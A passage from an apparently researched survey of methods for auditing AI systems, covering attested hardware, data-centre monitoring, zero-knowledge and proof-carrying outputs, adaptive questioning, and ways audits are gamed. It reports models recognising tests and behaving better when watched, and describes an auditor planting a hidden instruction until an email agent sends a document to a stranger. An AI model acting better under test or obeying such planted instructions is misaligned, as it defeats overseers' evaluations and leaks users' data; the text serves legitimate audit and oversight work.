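A customer can later send a prompt to the same model in protected hardware and receive a signed statement that links the answer to the audit result. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court to prove that the model in control during an accident had passed its audit.

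The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's cloud. Protection raised the price by a factor of 2.2, from $2.61 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Using an ordinary processor raised it by a larger factor, since a graphics processor did the same work for $0.12. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio is for the unprotected run. The listed prices imply about 48 times for the protected run. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. The paper estimates an overhead of perhaps five times with graphics processors that support protected execution.

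Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker. Running the audit on several makers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but then a flaw in any one product can leak the weights. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat protections of this kind. A developer that runs the audit in its own data centre has that access, so the auditor should prefer a machine hosted by someone else.

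### Capturing evidence at the data centre

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for an agreement between rival states that would hardly trust each other's chips. One side, here called the developer, operates the data centre, and the other, here called the auditor, wants to know what the data centre's processors are doing.

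Small devices on the network cables compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. Only the hashes go to the auditor. The developer keeps the data and lists which hashes belong to which request. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching data into computers with no outside connection, in a guarded room at its own facility.

The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each system verifies the data against the hashes, recomputes the model's output and checks whether the use was permitted. Only a minimal verdict leaves the room, and only if all the systems agree. The developer receives an exact copy of every message to the auditor, so the auditor's equipment can't secretly send out the weights. Simple optical parts, which both sides can inspect,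 copy the signals and keep them flowing in one direction.

Like the mail gateway in Zhao's example, the network devices record traffic whether or not the developer wants it recorded. They don't record a computation whose results leave by another route, such as a hidden radio signal. Cankaya therefore adds shielding, jamming and guards, and aims to reduce secret communication to less than a few thousand bits per second, not to zero. The equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built the whole system, and some parts don't exist yet, including a hardwired device that removes hidden messages from network traffic.

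Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the guarded room. Cankaya calculates that 100 graphics processors running zkLLM could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a 13-billion-parameter model. If no proof failed that day in a data centre with 200,000 processors, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. The calculation assumes that a proof can reproduce the server's output, but proofs use whole numbers, and imitating the server's floating-point rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

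### Recording a proof before acting on an answer

All these methods establish which computation took place. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, address whether the answer obeys a rule. Their proof-carrying output extends Necula's proof-carrying code from programs to individual answers. An authority publishes a rule $\varphi$ that a program can decide, and an answer $y$ to an input $x$ complies if $\varphi(x,y)=1$. The AI system supplies a formal proof that its answer complies, and an independent program, the validator, checks the proof.

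Before anyone acts on the answer, the organisation using the system commits to the input, the rule, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and a trusted time stamp. It records this commitment on an append-only ledger and reveals the proof only in an audit. The organisation can't invent a justification after something goes wrong, because the commitment would be dated too late. If someone finds a bug in one version of the validator, an auditor can tell which decisions relied on that version.

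Avni and colleagues built examples that calculate tax, check a self-driving car against rules about time and distance, and explain recommendations. The method can't handle ordinary prose. It also doesn't show that the input was genuine or the rule sensible, so a tax calculation based on a forged payslip can still have a valid proof.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for an auditor who wants to check a delivered result.

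| Method | What the auditor must trust | Cost | What stays secret | Offline | Reproducible | Non-interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment with the auditor's own challenge | The hash function | Re-running a few hundred records | Unopened records | Yes | Only if others believe the draw was random | No |
| Commitment with public randomness | The hash function, the randomness service and the registrar | Re-running a few hundred records | Unopened records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
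| Commitment with Fiat–Shamir | The hash function | Re-running thousands of records | Unopened records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The constraints, the proof system and sometimes its setup | Tens to thousands of times the original computation | The weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attested execution | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | About twice the price on the same processor | The weights and the test questions | Yes | The signature check, but not the test run | Yes, once both sides have loaded their files |
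| Cankaya's data-centre design | The auditor's own equipment, the guards and the inspections | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware | Everything except the verdict | Yes | Only while the developer keeps the data | No |
| Proof-carrying output | The validator, the ledger and the time stamp | Finding a formal proof for each answer | The proof, until the audit | Yes | Yes, once the proof is out | Only if the developer releases the proof unasked |

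The computation needed for a full proof is manageable for a small controller. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that a laptop proved a run of a language model with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds and verified the proof in half a second. Even at that speed, the developer of the braking network could prove all 100 commands from the ten seconds before a crash in less than half an hour.

Proving every answer isn't yet practical for a developer that handles billions of requests a day. The developer could instead commit to all its answers and use public randomness to choose a few hundred to prove. If the proofs are masked, the auditor could check them without seeing the model's weights or asking the developer anything.

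## Why offline and non-interactive audits fall short in practice

An auditor who receives one package and asks nothing further can only check claims that somebody thought of before the audit began. If METR's researchers had investigated the Hugging Face attack this way, they would have had only OpenAI's first 285 or so transcripts. Their count of agents would have been far too low, even if every hash had matched.

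### Choosing the next question

An adaptive auditor, who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, can need far fewer questions than one who fixes the whole list beforehand. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant whose income exceeds a secret cutoff between 0 and 100,000 euros, and the auditor wants to locate the cutoff to within 1,000 euros. A fixed list needs 99 incomes, one for every thousand. An adaptive auditor needs only seven, testing 50,000 first, then 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, and continuing to halve the remaining range.

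Finding the cutoff required adaptive questions, but the result is short to record and can be checked without them. If the model refuses an applicant at 41,000 and approves one at 42,000, a second auditor can confirm the finding by asking about those two cases, as long as the model has a single cutoff.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, compare the two approaches for audits of demographic parity, which requires a model to give favourable answers to two groups at similar rates. To estimate the gap between the groups to within $\varepsilon$, an auditor who asks about random people needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions. For certain linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and check whether the total is positive, an adaptive auditor needs on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For an error of one percentage point, the formulas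 give:

| Inputs to the model | Random questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 46,000 |

These theoretical bounds leave out constant factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The adaptive method also relies on knowing what type of model the company uses, and it loses its advantage as the model gets more complicated.

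People who test chatbots choose their next test based on what they have found so far. A tester who gets one forbidden answer by asking for a poem will try songs next. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of an audit midway, because some problems become visible only once the work has started.

### Checking a model with less data than training it

An auditor may also want to know whether a model is as good as its developer says. Suppose the developer reports an error rate of 15% and claims that no model of the same type does much better. The auditor can check the error rate with a modest sample. The second claim is harder to check, because finding the best model of that type would normally mean repeating the training.

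Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study whether the developer can help an auditor who doesn't trust it. The auditor has to become convinced that

$$L(h) \le L^* + \varepsilon,$$

where $L(h)$ is the model's error rate on the auditor's kind of data and $L^*$ is the lowest error rate that any model of that type achieves. An honest developer should nearly always succeed, and a dishonest one should nearly always fail, however much computing power it has.

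A bank, for example, might predict repayment from a single income cutoff. The developer points out that 8% of all applicants earn less than 30,000 euros and repay, while another 8% earn more than 30,000 and default. A cutoff of 30,000 or higher is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff is wrong about everyone in the second, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 8%. The auditor can check both percentages on a small random sample without searching for the best cutoff.

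Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models with $d$ cutoffs side by side. Learning such a model takes roughly $d$ examples and verifying it takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$, so with 10,000 cutoffs the developer needs about 10,000 examples and the auditor needs about 100. The guarantee is looser and allows up to about twice the lowest possible error rate. This reduction in examples doesn't require interaction, because the developer sends only one message.

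Interaction does help an auditor verify models of Fourier-sparse functions, a class that includes decision trees. Learning these functions efficiently seems to require correct answers for inputs the learner chooses, but the auditor has only random examples. The auditor therefore asks the developer for the answers and mixes in some requests whose answers it already knows. A lying developer can't tell which lies the auditor would notice. The protocol assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of functions for which verification takes about as much data as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds more protocols, also for certain functions with yes-or-no inputs. None of these results covers a large image classifier or a language model.

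In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) argue that conversations between a developer and an auditor are impractical. Both must be online at the same time, and the developer may have to repeat a lot of work for every auditor. If the developer agrees to do this only once, everyone else has to trust the auditor who took part.

One alternative is a certificate that the developer publishes with the model. Many training methods work by asking a long series of statistical questions about the data, such as which change to the weights would reduce the average error. Each question depends on the earlier answers. The certificate lists the answers, so a user can replay the method to recover every question, then check all the answers at once on their own data. With $k$ questions, the number of examples the developer needs grows with $\sqrt{k}$, while the number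 the user needs grows only with $\log k$. For a million questions, those factors are 1,000 and about 14. The user saves hardly any computation, though, because replaying the method takes about as long as running it. The certificates cover only methods that make no random choices or make them in a few rounds.

### Tests that the developer can prepare for

A fixed list of audit questions is much less useful once the developer knows the questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. This let Meta avoid a crackdown without paying to verify its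 advertisers systematically.

A company can also falsify its answers. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the lender can pass by changing two. The auditor could include five applications whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the lender's public website, but it would detect the changes only about 2.5% of the time.

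Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which answers the auditor checks. The lender answers 2,000 applications and commits to the answers, and the auditor then retrieves 400 of them through private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the lender's computer processes it against the whole table without learning which answer it returns. This takes about a millisecond for a small table. The lender can still bring the gap among all 2,000 down to the limit by changing ten answers, the same 0.5% as before. But the auditor's 400 may show a wider gap, so the lender would pass at most about half the time. To pass reliably, it has to change many more answers.

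In calculations with real datasets, hiding the test often roughly doubled the chance of catching the cheat. In one dataset, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, the chance stayed very low even with 50 known answers. The real chances may be lower, because the calculations assume the cheat makes enough changes to be sure of succeeding, and a careful cheat could succeed with fewer. The method also requires the lender's server to answer requests. An auditor who has the weights doesn't need the method, because they can run any questions privately.

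A company might instead answer honestly and change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang consider a company that keeps its answers to the audit questions the same, so that repeating the questions can't expose the change. Suppose a group has 20,000 members, the auditor asked about 10,000 chosen at random, and the model approves 60% of both halves. The company can switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 10,000 and refuses the other 10,000, which lowers the group's approval rate to 30%.

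If a model is simple, well-chosen questions leave the company little room to pass the audit with one model and deploy another. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that when a model can fit any set of answers, no questioning strategy, adaptive or fixed, protects better than random sampling. Large modern models nearly can. An evidence package is stronger than a live interface here, because a published hash of the weights exposes the switch if somebody can compare it with the product in use.

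*P2NIA* (2025) describes a fairness audit in which the company sends data to the auditor only once. The auditor specifies which group to examine and how many records it wants. The company runs its model on some of its own data and uses the results to generate an artificial dataset, with a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from it about a real person. The auditor calculates the fairness gap from this dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the company can cheat by changing the labels, since no cryptography ties them to the model. A zero-knowledge proof could tie them to the model but would require more computation, and the company would still choose the data.

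### Models that recognise a test

Even when the developer has never seen the questions, the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, as o3 did. Apollo Research reports that models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark have mentioned in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text and found signs of such awareness 16% of the time, even though the model had never mentioned it.

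An offline audit may make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested. A computer with no network connection has no customers, incoming mail or working websites, and a capable model could notice this. The auditor can replay recorded work instead, which looks more realistic but can't respond if the model does something new.

An auditor with access to the weights could instead suppress the model's signals of test awareness, as Anthropic did. Apollo Research wants developers to let outside evaluators do the same. The auditor would still have to show that the suppression didn't affect anything else.

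Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors plant distinctive data in their test sets. If a later model can reproduce that data, its developer probably trained it on the test questions.

### Selective evidence

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. In a test with 100 such requests, it has a 13% chance of giving no harmful answers. A developer that runs the test 20 times, with different random seeds, has a 94% chance of getting at least one perfect run. The developer can then submit only that run. The hashes will match, an auditor who uses the same seed will get the same answers, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run will be valid.

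Choosing the data has a similar effect. The developer of a pedestrian detector could prove its accuracy on 10,000 photographs taken on sunny days. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly point out that proving a company carried out its training computation correctly can't show whether it used skewed data or whether correct training produced a poor model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend registering tests in advance, which means the auditor writes down the questions, the measurements and the criteria for success before anybody sees a result. The plan should also fix the number of runs and require the developer to report every one, including runs that crashed. A developer could still run the test privately, find a seed that gives a perfect score and then register the plan. If the seeds come from a public random number that appears after registration, the developer can't use private runs to choose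 a favorable one.

Auditors can also bring their own data. With Ngo and Kim's certificates, each user checks the model against examples from their own setting. A hospital in Norway could reject a certificate that a hospital in Texas accepts, and both could be right. When the data are sensitive, the parties can use a cryptographic test like the one in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020), which hides the participants' data while the auditor queries the model.

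But the auditor's data may be unrepresentative too. The developer usually knows much better than the auditor how customers use the product, and privacy law may prevent the developer from sharing customers' requests. The auditor can at least ask for summary figures, such as the share of requests in each language, and compare the test data with them.

### Packages that go out of date

An audit package describes one version of a system on one date. If an audit takes three weeks and the developer updates the system every week, the report is three versions behind when it appears.

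Brundage and colleagues would require each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and to define which changes are large enough to need a new assessment. After such a change, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until an auditor had reviewed it. Alternatively, a certificate could expire after a fixed period.

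How often auditors return depends on how fast things change:

- Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough assessment once or twice a year may be enough.
- A new training run, a release or a serious incident triggers a review of its own.
- The behaviour of the live product and its configuration can change at any time, so software has to monitor them continuously and raise an alert when they depart from what the auditor certified.

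Continuous monitoring can't be offline, because the software needs a connection to the running system. An auditor also can't tell from a package alone whether it is out of date, so somebody has to compare it with the current product. Expiry dates avoid the need for live information, but a 90-day certificate may be wrong by the second day. As a compromise, the developer could deliver a new package every month, with hashes of the weights and settings in use on each day. An auditor could then work offline, but might discover a change four weeks late.

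There is no agreement yet on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new audit. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems change far more often than most regulated products, and that their behaviour can shift gradually. Replacing the model is an obvious reason for a new audit. Rewording one sentence of a chatbot's hidden instructions may matter as much or not at all, and the developer might have to repeat the tests to find out.

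### Claims about the organisation

Some claims are about what people do. Suppose a developer states that only two safety officers can switch off the gatekeeper on its test vehicles. The audit package lists two accounts with that permission. In an interview, an engineer mentions that the night shift uses one officer's password because the officer is asleep. The auditor couldn't have learned this from the list, and probably wouldn't have thought to ask about the night shift in advance.

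Auditors find it even harder to establish what staff knew. Emails and incident reports can show that a warning reached a manager, but not whether the manager understood it, and a company that fears auditors may put less in writing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview people in several departments and, at the highest assurance level, to inspect sites at short notice.

A second auditor cannot repeat an interview exactly, because the employee has already heard the questions and may have discussed them with a lawyer. Auditors can still record the questions, the answers and the reasons for their conclusions. An oversight body could then check whether the conclusions follow, or send somebody else to interview different employees. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, and would keep the company's objections on file so that readers can see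 how the auditor handled them.

### Two systems side by side

A camera that stops a factory press when a hand comes near might use a small neural network with fixed weights and always film the same machine under the same lamps. By contrast, the developer of the email agent in Zhao's example might change the agent's model, instructions or tools every two weeks.

| Part of the audit | Press camera | Email agent |
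|---|---|---|
| Confirming the version | Somebody reads the hash from the installed machine, and anyone can then compare it with the package | The auditor needs attested hardware or the developer's word, again after every update |
| Checking a precise rule | Certificates prove that small changes to chosen images don't alter the answer; checking them is offline, reproducible and non-interactive | A program compares a month's emails with the permissions; this is offline, reproducible and non-interactive if the logs are complete |
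| Testing new situations | The auditor takes photographs on site, then tests offline; others can repeat the test with the same photographs | The auditor attacks a working copy adaptively; others can replay the attacks that succeed |
| Keeping the result valid | New review if the weights, the camera or the workplace changes | New review after each significant update, with live monitoring in between |
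| Finding out who can override it | Site visit and interviews | Permission records and interviews |

Most of the camera audit can go into a package. The proofs cover only images very close to the chosen ones, so the auditor also needs photographs of hands in many positions. If the network recognises the hand in all of 3,000 such photographs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the network misses no more than about 0.1% of hands under those conditions. Taking the photographs requires a visit to the factory, but a second auditor can repeat the test with the stored photographs without going there.

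The package can go out of date even if the network hasn't changed. If the factory buys gloves in a new colour, the hash of the weights still matches, but the 3,000 photographs no longer represent the hands in front of the camera. The certificate should therefore list the gloves and lamps as conditions. A visitor may also find that workers have taped over the camera because it stops the press too often.

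The email agent's past actions are the easiest thing to include in an audit package. An auditor can check every email from March against policy P-7 on an isolated laptop, but the result is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in April, when it may have a new model and a calendar tool that can send invitations with attachments.

Testing how an agent could fail requires a search. The auditor might hide an instruction in a document, watch the agent ignore it, and rewrite the instruction until the agent sends the document to a stranger. Another auditor starting from scratch may never find the same attack. But the first auditor can easily share it, because anyone with the same version of the agent can replay the failure using the document, the tool responses and the random seed. A search that finds nothing is much harder to share, because its value as evidence depends on how skilled and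 persistent the auditor was.

The stored attacks also make the next update less work to check. The developer can run all of them against each new version and deliver the results with the new hashes, and an auditor with access to that version can re-run a sample. The auditor then needs to run a new adaptive search only when the developer changes the model, adds a tool or widens the agent's permissions.
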